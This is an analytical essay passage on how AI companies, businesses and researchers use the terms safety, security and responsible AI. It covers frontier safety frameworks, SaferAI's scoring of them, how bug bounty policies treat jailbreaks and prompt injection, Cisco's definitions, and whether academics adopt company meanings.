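A few agreements can't show what either institute would have studied under its old name. A better test would be to sort everything each institute published before and after the change, as Silva and Oduro did with conference papers. The change is clearer for people who study discrimination. In Britain they now have to seek support from other government programmes, and in the United States NIST no longer lists their subject among the skills it wants.

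## How companies use the words

A large AI company can use all three terms because each tends to belong to a different department. Responsible AI usually means published principles and the reviews that check products against them. Safety increasingly means testing the most capable models for catastrophic dangers. Security means protecting the company's models and its customers' data.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows the division. It covers only severe risks and leaves the rest to "Google's suite of AI responsibility and safety practices", which follow the company's AI Principles. Both names include the word "safety", so the division is only a tendency.

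Staff also use the labels to decide who should deal with a problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Amazon's explanation that a report of a made-up fact may be only "about responsible AI usage", with "no clear application security impact".

If the hospital complained to the company that supplies its chatbot's model, the responsible AI staff would probably handle the complaint about the leaflets for patients with poor English, and the security team would probably handle those about the forged prescription and the leaked test results. The frontier safety staff work on disasters, so they would probably handle none of the complaints, not even the one about the man told to take an antacid for chest pain.

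### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one.

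Google staff first identify a way a model could lead to disaster, such as a group using it to make a chemical weapon. They then work out the minimum capabilities a model would need for this to happen, and call this a critical capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

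Google tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. The testers give it tools and extra computing power because users will do the same. They also set an alert threshold to warn them that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. For example, if the critical level meant completing 80 of 100 test tasks, the alert might come at 60.

A model that triggers the alert gets a closer examination and a response plan, which usually includes two kinds of safeguard. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights. For example, Anthropic (2026) lists planting fake weights to catch intruders. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its use, make it harder for users to do harm. Anthropic classifies jailbreak detection as a deployment measure, not a security measure, and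 the European code makes a similar choice. If the model has reached the critical level, staff also write a safety case, and a governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Companies are less definite about what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. The first version of Anthropic's framework included a commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers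 with the weakest protections would set the pace".

That argument is plausible, but every company can use it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google also considers what other public models can do when judging how much risk a release would add. If each company relaxes its rules because its rivals have relaxed theirs, the frameworks give the public little protection.

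Frameworks can still make a company act. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level while it is still in development.

### Which dangers count

The twelve frameworks mostly cover the same few dangers, according to METR's list:

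| Danger | Frameworks that name it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological or similar weapons | 11 (all but Cohere's) |
| Cyberattacks | 10, and Cohere's names malware |
| Loss of control, or AI that automates AI research | 8 |
| Manipulation of people | 2 (Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Nvidia's and Cohere's) |

Anthropic says its policy is for catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence. It deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The policy's focus is close to the catastrophe conception of safety.

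Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions because they pay more attention to the setting in which people use a model. Nvidia lists unlawful discrimination "at-scale", and Cohere lists outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. A hiring model that marks women down could therefore be a frontier safety problem at these two companies but not at the other ten. Both companies cover discrimination only when it is illegal, which is narrower than what fairness researchers study.

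Cohere also leaves out nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Cohere explains that research on the likelihood of these dangers is "limited in [its] methodological maturity". By that standard, there is a strong case for including discrimination, because researchers have measured it for years.

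The law also affects which dangers a company lists. In April 2025 OpenAI moved manipulation out of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and into its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. The framework tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A year later OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. It covers the same four dangers as the European code: hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

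### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They marked the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and supervises the whole process, and the four areas count equally. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

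Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which supports Khlaaf and West's complaint that AI has no agreed limits.

The scores measure documents, not behaviour. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report. A careful company that writes little would score badly. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but two assessments that also used other evidence, such as published research, ranked Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since replaced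 the version of its framework that SaferAI marked.

The scores were low partly because the companies and their examiners meant different things by safety. The companies had written plans for preventing catastrophe, and SaferAI graded them by the standards of engineers who manage the safety of whole systems.

### What counts as a security flaw

Many companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty, so they have to say publicly what counts as a flaw. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 40% offered bounties and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and those companies treated some kinds very differently from others:

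| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

Most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, even though a jailbreak is a deliberate attack, so intent doesn't explain this pattern. Google excludes them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI says such problems "cannot be fixed directly". These companies treat a security flaw as something that harms the company or another customer and that an engineer can repair. Anthropic, by contrast, includes bug bounties among its defences against jailbreaks.

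Some companies separate safety reports from security reports. Eight of them, including OpenAI and GitHub, provide a different form, email address or other channel for the excluded AI problems and pay nothing for these reports.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving the same companies, and with 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences. The policies concentrate on access to data and on attacks such as copying a model. More than half the papers are about adversarial examples, poisoning and model copying. Adversarial examples and model copying account for less than 10% of the incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41%, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about such content.

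The choice of sources explains some of this gap. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults people than the quiet theft of a model. Papers at security conferences are about attacks, and a sample from FAccT would have contained far more about discrimination. A company may also deal with bias through its responsible AI staff without offering a bounty for it. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what these companies mean by "security" than of which harms they take seriously.

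A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor's policy leaves them out, but the company, which makes a programming assistant, has repaired a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.

### What other businesses mean by responsible AI

Stanford HAI checked which standard tests developers had reported for seven leading models of 2025. Nearly all the developers published results on general ability, such as mathematics and programming. Most results were missing for nine responsible AI benchmarks, on subjects such as bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine. Stanford HAI points out that developers also run their own tests, but outsiders can't use these to compare companies because each company's tests are different.

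Most businesses use AI without building frontier models, and they understand responsible AI mainly as legal compliance and information security. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders outside China in 2025. Asked what influenced their decisions on responsible AI, 60% named the European Union's data protection law and 43% its AI Act. The next most common answers were an international standard for managing AI (36%) and the NIST framework (33%).

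The information security department most often owned AI governance, at 21% of organisations, while internal audit or ethics staff owned it at only 5%. Asked which risks were relevant, 74% of respondents chose inaccuracy and 72% cybersecurity. Only 30% chose fairness, which is central to what research papers mean by responsible AI. Only 12% chose national security, so these firms seldom consider the dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover.

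Interviews with practitioners are consistent with this. When interviewers raised "AI safety", software developers talked about invented facts and privacy leaks, which are ordinary business concerns. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that attacks were the security team's job, and this may have been how their employers divided the work.

Before chatbots became popular, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the US population and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important overall than the public did, and emphasised different ones. A company that lets its engineers decide what responsible AI covers may therefore end up with a list its customers wouldn't choose.

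### Cisco's definitions

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* defines AI security as keeping AI accountable and protecting it, at every stage from development to use, against tampering, unauthorized use and attacks that stop it working. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

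Cisco's definition of security, like Lin and colleagues', is mostly about attackers, but it also includes accountability, which applies even when there is no attacker. If an assistant deletes a folder by mistake and leaves no record of who told it to, Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure, while Cisco could call the missing record a security failure. Cisco includes accountability because agents act with permissions that belong to people, and it wants those people to be able to check and control what the agents do.

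Cisco's definition of safety is further from the researchers'. It describes good behaviour in general and doesn't mention harm. Because it includes fairness and transparency, it covers much of what academic papers call responsible AI. A lender's model that doesn't explain its decisions to applicants could be unsafe by Cisco's definition even if every decision were correct.

If a user jailbreaks a chatbot to produce racist abuse, Lin and colleagues would call this a security problem. Cisco would record the jailbreak under one of its 40 attack techniques and the abuse under one of its 25 categories of harmful content. Keeping both records is sensible because one team may need to block the technique while another improves the filter. But Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a broad framework. In a table in its report, Cisco gives its own framework full marks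 on all seven points of comparison and gives no other framework full marks on more than one.

### Is safety a new name for ordinary product work?

Khlaaf and West object when companies treat tests of a model's abilities as safety assessments. A harsher version is that companies use the word "safety" for work they would do anyway to improve a product.

A company could present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress in responsible AI. For example, Stanford HAI's list of responsible AI benchmarks includes SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy on which a model that knows more will tend to do better. Tests of hacking ability raise a different problem, because a result that worries the public may also attract customers. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, for example, reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity".

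Companies can reply that somebody has to test the most capable models first, and that outsiders usually can't until the company gives them access. Companies can also watch for misuse across all their users, while a university might study a few hundred volunteers. Some evidence exists only inside a company. Google, for example, may judge whether its models are close to automating AI research by looking at how much they have sped up its own researchers.

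One way to judge the charge is to ask whether a company would do the same work if the danger didn't exist. The company would still improve accuracy, because customers pay for that. It would have much less reason to stop its chatbot from explaining nerve agents, because such safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate chemists. The charge is therefore stronger against some responsible AI benchmarks than against the safeguards in frontier frameworks. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to classify. They contribute to safety if a bad result changes what the company does, but Stelling and colleagues found so many phrases like "as appropriate" in the frameworks that outsiders often can't predict whether a bad result would change anything.

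### Do academics adopt the companies' meanings?

Academics have many chances to pick up these meanings, since nearly half of recent language papers use a closed company model and many have a company co-author. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests may start from its developer's list of what it should refuse. The proposed NeurIPS rules on safety claims also suggest some company influence, because the abilities that would bring a small model under them, such as hacking without human help and helping with weapons, closely resemble the dangers in company frameworks.

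But most academic safety research doesn't follow the companies' list. Only about 1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection were mainly about dangers of that kind. Ideas also move from researchers to companies. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model, and Piao and colleagues found no company that explicitly accepted reports of such attacks before Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The idea of a frontier safety framework came from METR, which is not an AI developer.

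Laws may spread the companies' vocabulary more effectively than research funding does. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have drawn on company frameworks in their rules for frontier AI. Anyone who studies those rules has to use "safety" in roughly the companies' sense, whoever funds the research.

It is hard to tell how much of the shared vocabulary comes from researchers' dependence on companies. The studies of company ties counted affiliations, funding and the use of models, but did not examine how authors defined their terms. A better test would compare definitions in papers on the same subject by authors with and without company funding.

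In security research, at least, companies are more likely to pay for findings that fit their own meaning of the word. A student may earn a bounty for finding a way to copy a company's model, but will usually have to use the feedback form to report that the same model gives worse answers to patients with poor English.
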